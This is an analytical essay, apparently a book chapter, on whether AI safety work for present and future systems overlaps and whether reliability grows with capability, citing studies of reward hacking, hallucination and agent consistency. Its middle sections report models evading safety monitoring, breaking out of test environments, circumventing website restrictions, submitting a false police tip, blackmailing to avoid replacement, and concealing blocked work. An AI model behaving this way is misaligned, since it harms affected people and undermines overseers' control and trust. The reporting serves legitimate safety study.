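Critics of early alignment research point out that much of it was about the wrong kind of system. In 2015 MIRI was thinking about general scientific reasoners, and many of its researchers studied the mathematics of ideally rational agents. Developers instead built language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing. This is the kind of mistake we would expect from nearsightedness, and it is a reason to doubt that today's theories will fit the systems of 2040.

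Defenders of early work reply that very different systems can share the same problem. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls working on AI's risks as early as 2016. A paper he co-wrote that year discussed a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess and so might switch off its own vision. Language models that game their grading have the same fault. Christiano and his colleagues first tested training from human feedback on video games and simulated robots, years before developers used it on chatbots.

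The reply works better for experiments and descriptions of problems than for abstract theory. Solving a problem is also much harder than foreseeing it, since models still game their rewards ten years after the cleaning robot example. Training from human feedback made chatbots more useful as well as easier to control, so it probably helped speed up the race that safety researchers now want to slow.

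The objection matters less if dangerous systems are only a year or two away, since they would probably resemble today's models. But if Erdil's median date of 2040 is more accurate, today's researchers could be preparing for a kind of AI that nobody will build.

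## The case for treating present and future problems together

Researchers who choose problems that today's systems share with later ones reduce the risk of preparing for AI that nobody will build. People who recommend this make two claims. The political claim is that people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction need the same institutions, such as independent testing, incident reporting and liability for damage. The technical claim is that today's failures are early forms of more dangerous ones, so work on them also helps with the later ones. Either claim could be true without the other, since a government might use one testing agency for two dangers that have nothing in common technically.

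### The same institutions for different reasons

Brauner and Chan, who had volunteered to help collect signatures for the 2023 statement on extinction, argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that present and future harms have common causes: nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend, and competition pushes organisations to use them without enough checks. The Dutch tax authority, for instance, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud on the basis of AI risk profiles, and its demands for repayment pushed them into poverty.

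Brauner and Chan propose public oversight of the computing power and data that AI companies use, independent audits of those companies, human control over critical decisions, and a shift of money from making AI smarter to making it safer and studying its effects on society. Audits seem most likely to help with both present and future problems, because auditors have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could also look for systems that evade human control. Monitoring computing power would help mainly with future problems. It would reveal a company training an enormous model, but a program that scores families for fraud probably needs so little computing power that the monitors would never notice it.

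Testing and incident reporting can serve both people concerned with present harms and those concerned with future ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Testers looking for dangerous abilities had helped to cause a present harm. The institute then published an account of the incident and stopped giving models internet access by default. After this and similar incidents, Anthropic asked outside testers to seal off their test systems, tell the model exactly what is off limits and monitor it in real time, according to its *Improving our alignment and security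 efforts* (2026).

Liability works better for present harms than for future ones. Air Canada had to compensate a passenger its chatbot misled, and a similar rule could make the seller of an invoice-processing agent pay for the agent's bookkeeping errors. The threat of a lawsuit might also make a company more careful with a dangerous model, but a company cannot lose more than it is worth. One worth $1 trillion would go bankrupt whether it caused $1 trillion or $100 trillion in damage, and if people permanently lost control of AI, no court could make anyone pay.

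### Agreeing without sharing a reason

Business managers often deal with near and distant risks together. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, give the example of a chemical company that must prevent spills now while preparing for long-term changes that threaten its whole way of operating. They suggest that people focused on short-term AI risks and those focused on long-term ones should use the same method, placing each risk on a grid by likelihood and impact. In their tentative version, extinction is unlikely but would have an enormous impact, while bias is almost certain but has a smaller impact. An organisation can then reduce a risk, pass it to someone else, stop the activity that causes it or knowingly tolerate it.

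The grid would help people find out where they disagree, but it ranks problems by importance, which does not settle when to work on them. Risk managers also ask how much they could improve their control over a danger. That question is more relevant to timing, but for superintelligence, people who would wait and people who would start now answer it differently.

Some critics would refuse to fill in the grid because they think that even listing extinction as a risk gives undeserved influence to the people who worry about it. Sætra and Danaher quote the linguist Emily Bender, who says that people worried about extinction are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. Sætra and Danaher see perhaps a slim chance that such critics would accept the kind of truce Stix and Maas have suggested, limited to a few shared aims such as auditing algorithms and banning military AI.

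People who disagree about their reasons can still agree on a rule and leave the reasons aside, which constitutional lawyers call an incompletely theorised agreement. For example, a trade union and a foundation worried about extinction might both support a law that makes AI developers report serious incidents within three days, without agreeing on how likely extinction is. The union wants to hear about hiring software that rejects older applicants, and the foundation wants to hear about agents that escape from test environments.

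Such an agreement has to be specific. If the union and the foundation agree only that companies should develop AI responsibly, they commit no one to anything. The agreement can also break down over details. When the legislature asks which systems the law should cover, the foundation may suggest covering only the most capable models, which would leave out most hiring software.

### Where the two agendas still compete

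Shared institutions still have limited budgets. Suppose a new testing agency can hire 20 people. It needs statisticians and access to applicants' records to audit hiring software for bias, and security engineers to find out whether a model can break out of a sealed computer. One law can give the agency the power to do both, but hiring more statisticians means hiring fewer engineers.

Sætra and Danaher report that the AI researcher Mark Riedl objected to the focus on extinction because research funding and attention are limited. The experiments in which alarming headlines failed to distract the public do not refute his objection, since they did not cover budgets. Brauner and Chan's plan to take money from capability research would give both camps more, but they would still have to divide it.

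Work on present and future safety problems competes least when an organization can postpone other work instead. In spring 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Customers waiting for those features bore much of the burden. A regulator or a university department has no products to postpone, so it may have to take people from one safety project to staff another.

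### How small cheats might become large ones

If the technical claim is right, the two agendas would compete less, because the same work would serve both. Anthropic's alignment researchers study cases in which a model alters records, hides a change to a program or mislabels a transcript. They call these "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models", because developers can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

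Reward hacking is a good candidate for an early form of something worse. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain it by the gap between what developers want and what they measure:

Δ = r* − r̃

Here r* is the real value of a model's output, and r̃ is the score that output gets in training. Reward hacking occurs when training pushes the model towards outputs that raise r̃ but lower r*.

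Suppose a developer trains an invoice agent by giving it one point for each payment it matches to an invoice, whether or not the match is correct. The agent can correctly match 90 of 100 payments. If it assigns the other ten at random and gets them all wrong, its score rises from 90 to 100. If each wrong match costs the company as much as a correct one saves, the real value falls from 90 to 80, and Δ, the real value minus the score, goes from 0 to −20. More training on this score will make the agent better at guessing confidently.

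Wang and colleagues trace several familiar faults to this gap. Models write too much and flatter their users because human raters have tended to reward both. They also make up reasoning, because a grader that checks only the final answer cannot distinguish sound reasoning from invented reasoning. More capable models can also rewrite the tests meant to check their work. If this account is right, some of the unreliability customers complain about has the same cause as the behaviour alignment researchers fear.

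Anthropic tested whether small cheats lead to worse behaviour. It trained a large model on 80 automatically scored tasks from its real training programme. In each task, a model had already cheated or reviewers had found a way to cheat. The researchers then put the trained model into simulated situations, with another language model imitating the computers it tried to use.

The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other systems, including those of outside organisations. It would tamper with its own reward and give advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring in order to cheat. In the cybersecurity scenarios, neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

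The comparison with the earlier version of the model is good evidence that the training caused the change. But Anthropic deliberately picked environments with loopholes, and ordinary training contains a much smaller share of such environments. Anthropic also does not think cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment.

Anthropic's remedies are mostly quality control. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training after a model started writing notes to a nonexistent reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of them and put those back only after fixing them. Some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic also found that training tasks designed to teach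 aligned behaviour can greatly reduce reward hacking.

The value of working on present and future problems together does not depend much on when dangerous systems arrive. For example, a training environment that rewards a model for faking test results makes it a worse programming assistant now, and removing that environment may also make a later model less dangerous.

Narrow faults do not always spread, though. Earlier research found that a model that learned to write insecure code also misbehaved in unrelated ways. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) confirmed this for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but of 12 openly available models, only two became misaligned consistently and six never did. This does not contradict Anthropic's result, which concerned reward hacking rather than insecure code. Both consistently misaligned models had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.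 If size is the reason, researchers who can afford only small models may miss the problem. Anthropic's studies of automated research also leave open whether methods transfer to larger models.

### Working around restrictions on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of misbehaviour that had happened outside a simulation. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access code, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. The effects were minimal, and Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the hacking incidents of the summer.

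One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and the model indicated that it might have information about a killing. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them almost 12 weeks later, and might never have known otherwise. This is a good argument for compulsory incident reporting, whether or not one is worried about extinction.

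Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when a restriction keeps Claude from completing a task, Claude works around it instead of stopping. Customers want some persistence, since an agent that gives up at the first obstacle is of little use. But a more capable model can get past more obstacles. A tendency that leads today's model to dodge a fee could lead a later one to break into a server, so the technical claim is plausible here.

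The same case also shows that a remedy can carry over badly. In tests in 2025, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96% of scenarios in which, for example, its fictional employer planned to replace it. Claude Haiku 4.5 got perfect scores on such tests, according to The Jerusalem Post, but still submitted the false tip. Whatever stopped the blackmail did not stop a different kind of misbehaviour in a model of the same generation. For today's remedies to work on superintelligence, as some researchers expect, they would have to carry over across a much larger gap.

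Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely and has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting off access works immediately, even if nobody understands why the model misbehaved, but Anthropic cannot do the same for customers who pay for an agent that uses the web.

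### What happened with human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a historical test of the technical claim. Alignment researchers developed it with future systems in mind, and developers later used it on chatbots. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team applied it to GPT-3. The team hired 40 contractors to write good answers for the model to imitate. The contractors also ranked several answers to the same request, and the team trained a second model to predict their rankings. The team then trained the language model to give answers that the second model would score highly.

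The contractors preferred answers from the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those from the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks that called for using only the information in the request, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The training did not reduce bias, and InstructGPT still made simple mistakes.

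These results are evidence against relying on larger models to improve reliability. A model gave people more useful answers than one over a hundred times its size because researchers had worked on the problem. The results also support the technical claim, though in the less usual direction, since research meant for future systems reduced a present harm.

Critics think the same success did harm by speeding up capability research. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way, in late 2022, and by January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. In the forum discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic attributed most of this success to RLHF. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capability research as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft.

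A researcher who had worked on the method thought the effect was small. The critic estimated that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 to $500 billion, so $10 billion would add 2 to 5%. The researcher guessed that this would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. The critic replied that money attracted by ChatGPT probably sped up AGI three to five times as much as other AI investment, which would make the effect three to ten weeks. Both were guessing, and neither could quantify the effect of a more intense race.

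They also disagreed about whether RLHF deserved the credit. Others thought that people liked ChatGPT because it was free and easy to use, or that training on good example conversations would have worked about as well. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users soon after its release. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If that guess was right, RLHF prevented the kind of harm that Brauner and Chan complain about, and preventing it helped to sell chatbots.

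One participant in the discussion argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, alignment researchers had done neither good nor harm by developing it themselves. The reply was that doing something sooner matters, even if somebody would have done it eventually. The benefit of developing RLHF sooner was that users got more truthful answers earlier, and the drawback was that companies also got a profitable product earlier.

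Three to ten weeks is similar to the six-week delay that Anthropic recently imposed on its next model. That would be a small sacrifice for a method that also helped people control much more capable systems, but RLHF may not do that. Wang and colleagues count RLHF's second model, which predicts what raters will like, among the imperfect measures that language models learn to exploit. Developers who used RLHF on chatbots got this weakness along with the benefits of the alignment research, and it may matter more as models get better at finding loopholes.

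### Deception and lost work

The technical claim is weakest for a system that knows when people are testing it and hides what it would otherwise do. Today's models give researchers only mild examples to study. Upstox, an Indian broker that publishes business news, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned explicitly about whether it was being tested and generally behaved somewhat better when it suspected it was. Anthropic did not think this had kept the company from finding important problems, and a dangerously deceptive model would not be so open about its suspicions.

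The hacking incidents of summer 2026 did not involve deception either. Anthropic found that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, so investigators could reconstruct them. The behaviour was reckless, and Claude still attacked the systems even when researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that they were real.

Researchers can study only the failures they notice, so their examples would not include a model that deceived them successfully. Practice on visible cheating could even mislead them, because a model trained until it stops cheating in tests may have lost the tendency or may have learned to recognise tests, and its scores would be the same in both cases.

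How much present work carries over also depends on how future systems will fail. *The Hot Mess of AI*, published on Anthropic's research blog in February 2026, examines whether failing systems will consistently pursue goals that nobody intended or take nonsensical actions that serve no goal. If they act erratically, making AI more reliable will be a large part of making it safe, but if they pursue the wrong goal, greater reliability will make them better at achieving it.

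Displacement is not an alignment failure. When a publisher asks an image generator for a cover and gets a good one, the system has done what its developer and user wanted. In the notation above, Δ is zero, but the illustrator has still lost the commission. A better-aligned generator would follow the publisher's instructions more closely, so the illustrator would lose more work.

The shared institutions would not help the illustrator much either. A safety tester would approve the generator, and nobody would file an incident report when a publisher bought a generated cover. A court might award damages if the developer had copied the illustrator's pictures unlawfully, but a developer with a licence for every picture would owe nothing to the artists who lost work. To help them, a legislature would need a separate policy, such as retraining grants or a levy on AI companies.

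## Does reliability improve as capability does?

The company with the erratic invoice agent gains from waiting only if the next model is more consistent as well as more capable. That depends on the task. On short, simple questions, the best models of late 2026 are right almost every time. On longer tasks, they succeed more often than older models did, but an agent may still fail at a task it has completed before. A few faults, such as guessing instead of admitting ignorance, seem to depend more on how developers train and test their models than on how capable the models are.

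### Fifteen models in two years

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks in which an agent has to search the web, handle files and reason through several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and pays refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so Rabanser's team used the remaining 26.

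Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set its *temperature*, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. The remaining differences between runs came from causes such as rounding errors and the load on the company's servers. The researchers then repeated the tasks under changed conditions, rewording each request in five ways, making some of the agent's tools fail, and altering the format of dates and other data. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.

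| Dimension | What the researchers measured | What changed in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether five runs of a task gave the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost | Very little |
| Robustness | Accuracy under changed conditions, divided by normal accuracy | Most models already coped with failing tools and new formats; gains on reworded requests were modest |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's confidence matched its results | Confidence became more realistic on average |
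| Safety | How often an agent broke rules, and how much harm that could do | Clearly fewer violations |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. Over the two years, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both.

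The improvement in predictability is less useful than it sounds. An agent is well *calibrated* if its reported confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose an invoice agent reports 70% confidence in every match and gets 70% of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a clerk decide which matches to check. To be useful for that, the agent has to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Newer models were generally better at this on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest were worse.

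Rabanser and colleagues suspect that calibration and rule-following improved because developers deliberately trained for them, but they can't confirm this because companies keep their training methods secret. Consistency, which developers may have worked on less, did not simply rise with accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can attempt a task in more ways and so varies more from run to run.

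The study has clear limits. Twenty-six tasks is a small sample, each test set used only one way of connecting the models to their tools, and a language model judged the safety violations. According to the study, real agents may also be less consistent than the ones tested, since developers often use a higher temperature to get the best results.

### What the consistency score can hide

The part of the consistency score that concerns results has a simple formula. If an agent solves a task in a fraction p of its attempts, its score for that task is

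C = (2p − 1)²

An agent that solves the task 90% of the time scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64. Its chance of succeeding five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so a company that runs it once every weekday should expect at least one failure in about two weeks out of five.

| Success rate on a task | Consistency score | Chance of five successes running |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.001% |
| 50% | 0 | 3% |
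| 90% | 0.64 | 59% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 95% |

The consistency score is the same for success rates of 10% and 90%, because an agent that nearly always fails is as consistent as one that nearly always succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues designed it this way to measure reliability separately from capability. As a result, an agent can become much more useful without becoming more consistent.

Suppose an old agent always fails on 60 of a company's 100 tasks, always succeeds on 20, and succeeds half the time on the other 20. Its average consistency score is 0.8. A new agent always succeeds on 60, always fails on 20, and succeeds half the time on the other 20, so it also scores 0.8. The company can now rely on the agent for 60 tasks instead of 20, but it still can't predict the outcome on 20 tasks.

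The finding that consistency hardly improved shows that newer agents' results still vary on some tasks, but those tasks may be harder than the ones on which older agents' results varied. The finding therefore doesn't mean that waiting achieves nothing.

### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a system with perfect accuracy would also be reliable, since it would be perfectly consistent and could be certain of every answer without being overconfident. But they consider this irrelevant in practice, because agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks. Until that changes, two agents with the same average score can differ in how predictably they fail, so reliability still needs to be studied separately.

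They also expect this situation to last, because researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. That is a good prediction about tests, but a company's invoices do not get harder every year. If the company keeps its agent on the same work, it may come close to the point where the objection is correct as models improve. If it gives each new model more difficult work, it may never reach that point.

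METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how long the first company would wait. In the formula given earlier, an agent that has an even chance on tasks of length h succeeds with probability p on tasks of length

t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/b)

If b is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success has a horizon of 6.75 hours at 80% and about 16 minutes at 99%. All three horizons grow at the same rate as long as b stays constant. The table shows how long an agent that now succeeds at a task half the time would take to become more reliable at it.

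| Required success rate | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 99% | 6.6 | 2 years | 3.9 years |
| 99.9% | 10 | 3 years | 5.8 years |

Only the first row is close to anything METR measures. The other rows depend on the curve keeping its shape at very high success rates, which nobody has shown. Still, the calculation illustrates why people who see an AI system succeed for the first time often expect dependable products too soon. A system can go from always failing a task to succeeding half the time in one model release, then take years to succeed almost always.

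There is evidence that the length of tasks agents can complete has grown steadily at stricter standards of reliability. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, compared with under ten minutes a year earlier. That is at least a threefold increase in a year, similar to the rate implied by METR's older doubling time. But METR's stricter threshold of 80% still allows one failure in five, and Naam's comparison with figures from inside AI companies suggests that the horizons for messy work are many times shorter.

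### Do larger models make more mistakes?

The abstract of *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) begins, "Bigger language models are less reliable." If that were generally true, waiting for larger models would make the problem worse. The paper mainly measures what happens within a single long answer. Chakrabarti had models write long factual responses, used Claude with web search to check each claim, and estimated how often a model made unsupported claims at the start of a response and how much that rate rose by the end.

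The largest set of results comes from testing Qwen3, a family of openly available models from Alibaba, on the LongFact++ question set. The last two columns below are derived from the first two measurements.

| Parameters | Error rate at the start | Relative rise | Error rate at the end | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | about 72% | 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | about 57% | 19 |
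| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | about 49% | 23 |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | about 42% | 20 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | about 34% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | about 28% | 17 |

Between the beginning and end of a response, the largest model's error rate rises by 152.8%, eleven times the relative rise for the smallest. But it starts so low that the largest model is still far more accurate at the end than the smallest is at the beginning. Larger models are more accurate throughout a response, and the error rate at the end falls with every increase in size.

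The relative rise is also a misleading way to compare these models. An error rate of 63% can rise by at most 59% before it reaches 100%, so it could never rise by 152.8%. In percentage points, the error rate rises most in the 4-billion-parameter model and somewhat less in the largest.

The results on the other two sets of questions are less reassuring. On biographies, and on people and things that users had asked real chatbots about, the 32-billion-parameter model made slightly more unsupported claims overall than the 14-billion-parameter one, though both did much better than the smallest model.

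Chakrabarti also found that one unsupported claim makes another more likely. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model again had a lower base rate. After a supported claim, its next claim was unsupported about 29% of the time, compared with 74% for the smallest model. After an unsupported claim, the rates would be about 50% and 80%, respectively.

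More worryingly, a common way to detect hallucinations worked less well after a model had already made a false claim. The method is to ask the model the same thing several times and check whether its answers differ in meaning. This signal was about 30% weaker for false claims that followed another false claim than for the first in a series, although the later ones were almost four times as common. Chakrabarti could prevent 35 to 74% of the later unsupported claims by adjusting the model's word choices, but only by running a stronger model alongside it to show where the two disagreed. Most users don't have a model stronger than their best one.

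These results all come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, without extended reasoning or web search. No person checked a sample of Claude's verdicts. The paper gives good reason to trust the end of a long answer less than the beginning, but it does not show that more capable models produce more false statements for their users.

### Why models guess

Some hallucinations should disappear as models improve, while others follow from what developers reward, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spelled out the word and found one D. A company troubled by this kind of error could sensibly wait for the better model.

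Birthdays are different because no pattern connects a person's name to a date. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A more capable model can't work out a birthday it never learned, so the best it can do is look the date up or say that it doesn't know.

The paper proves a lower bound on how often a model gets such facts wrong after the first stage of training, when it learns to imitate text, including how often people state various things. Even if every sentence in that text is true, the model's error rate will be at least roughly the share of these facts that appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. This is because the number of facts seen once indicates how many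 others the model has not seen at all, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can assume there are many more to find.

This lower bound applies to models after the first stage of training, and developers can get models below it later. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a list of answers and a calculator, which says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Developers could move their models in that direction, but the usual tests discourage them. Suppose a model is 30% sure of an answer. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and saying "I don't know" earns none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine scored answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for saying "I don't know".

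They would tell the model how confident it needs to be, and deduct points for mistakes accordingly. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer costs

t/(1 − t)

points, while "I don't know" costs nothing. At t = 0.9, the penalty is nine points. The model that is 30% sure would now expect 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 points from guessing and should decline. One that is 95% sure would expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points and should answer.

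OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a shorter article about the same research, says that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models but still hallucinated. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a version of the argument published in Nature that May, reports that the problem persists even in state-of-the-art models.

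According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, set a record of 57% correct answers on a knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis. But when it lacked the answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten. If that rate applies to the other 43% of questions, it gave false answers to a little under 39% of the whole test. A model that answered only half as many questions correctly but declined the rest would rank lower on accuracy but give no false answers.

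Kalai and colleagues do not measure how much their scoring rule would reduce hallucination. Developers also decide what to reward in their own training, regardless of how public tests are scored, so the tests only partly explain the problem. But changing a scoring rule does not require a more capable model, so there is little reason to delay this part of the work.

### Which safety measures followed capability in 2024

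In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, a group led by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, tried to find out which safety problems would shrink as models grew. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. The group wanted researchers to spend less time on problems that larger models would probably solve.

They first collected several dozen models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They calculated one capability score per model from these, using the combination of test results on which the models differed most. Among models trained for conversation, this score captured about 71% of the variation in test results. They then ranked the same models on tests meant to measure safety and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings were identical, and −100% means one was the reverse of the other.

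| What the safety test measured | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Satisfying users in conversation (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| Calibration | 20.1% |
| Resisting jailbreaks that people had written | −31.4% |
| Avoiding flattery of the user's opinion | −66.8% |
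| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety tests largely measured capability, and plausible arguments were a poor guide to which ones did. For example, people had argued that a smarter model would be harder to trick. That was true on some older tests with misleading wording, but not for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions.

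The table supports deferring work on some problems but not others. In 2024, a researcher could expect scale to make models less prone to common misconceptions but more prone to flattery. But correlations only compare models with each other, so they do not show whether any model is good enough. Five models that score 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54% on a truthfulness test could have scores that correlate perfectly with capability, even though each model gets about half the questions wrong.

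The calibration result also shows why a problem can improve over time without improving with capability. In 2024 the more accurate models were not much better calibrated than the others, yet Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had clearly improved by 2026. The most natural explanation, which they suggest, is that developers worked on it.

Whether reliability seems to improve with capability also depends on the measure. The *Brier score*, a popular measure of calibration, takes the squared difference between a model's confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Ren and colleagues found that it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a language test, whereas the calibration error in the table did not follow accuracy closely. The predictability part of Rabanser's overall score, about a third of the total, is a Brier score, so it probably goes up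 when agents become more accurate, even if their confidence is no better matched to their results. Overall reliability rose only slightly even though greater accuracy probably raised this part of the score.

### Results from 2026

The best evidence that reliability can come with capability is from the newest test of simple questions, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote 136 small tasks in four versions each. In one, the model looks at a picture and counts the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. They put each of the 544 questions to 18 models six times, then estimated how often a model would get all four versions of a task right in four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

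| Model | Average success | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Models with higher average success were nearly always more reliable, and each company's larger models generally did better than its smaller ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's answers hardly varied when given exactly the same question again. It answered 97.9% of questions correctly at least once in four attempts and 97.5% correctly all four times. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 83.6% and 52.6%.

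These questions were harder for AI than they look because they included only ones that at least one earlier model had failed. People working without a calculator or the internet got 90.8% of the original versions right. By that standard, several models are already more accurate than a typical person at simple tasks, though their remaining failures are odd. About three quarters of wrong answers came from misreading an image.

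General capability still does not determine reliability. The top two models on Epoch's capability index, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are almost 19 percentage points apart in the last column. Refusals and answers that ran out of space explain only about three of those points. Letting a model reason more when it answers can also improve reliability. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right on 35.3% of tasks at its lowest effort setting and 67.6% at its highest, so a customer can gain some reliability without waiting for a new model.

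On longer work, which agent ranks higher can depend on whether the user needs one success or several. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) had agents attempt programming tasks in unfamiliar software five times each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 47 tasks completely at least once, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks on all five attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so on only nine. Claude Opus 5.5 was therefore more capable, judged by its best results, but less reliable. A team that can test several attempts and keep the best would choose Claude, but a company that runs an agent unattended would have reason to choose GPT.

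The gap between what an agent can do and what it does reliably can be wide. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5 that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The agent solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. Ambiguous instructions caused some of the variation, and a customer can often clarify those without a better model.

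Researchers disagree about whether worse conditions mainly make agents less consistent or leave them unable to do a task at all. *Claw-Eval* (2026) caused up to 60% of an agent's tool requests to fail or run late. Agents could still usually finish a task in at least one of three attempts, but they finished it in all three much less often. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) added hazards to tasks, and success among the five strongest models fell from 92.9% to 46.3%. Most of the lost tasks were ones that a model could no longer solve in any of four attempts. The results probably differ because an agent can get past a temporary fault by trying again, whereas a lasting obstacle requires a skill it may not have.

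The hazards lowered the strongest models' scores by 46.7 percentage points and the weakest models' scores by 24.5. Part of this difference arises because a model that solves few tasks has few to lose. But the ranking also changed. GPT-6 Astra was fifth on the clean tasks and first on the hazardous ones, so a buyer who looked only at the clean results would have picked a worse agent for difficult conditions.

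Honesty about failure is another part of trustworthiness that does not necessarily improve with capability. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol in November 2026, it reported that they took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI found that extra instructions in its coding tool greatly reduced these omissions. An invoice agent that leaves out a payment because it cannot open a file may do little harm if it tells the clerk, but if it presents the month's accounts as complete, the clerk has no reason to check for a missing payment.

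### What would settle the question

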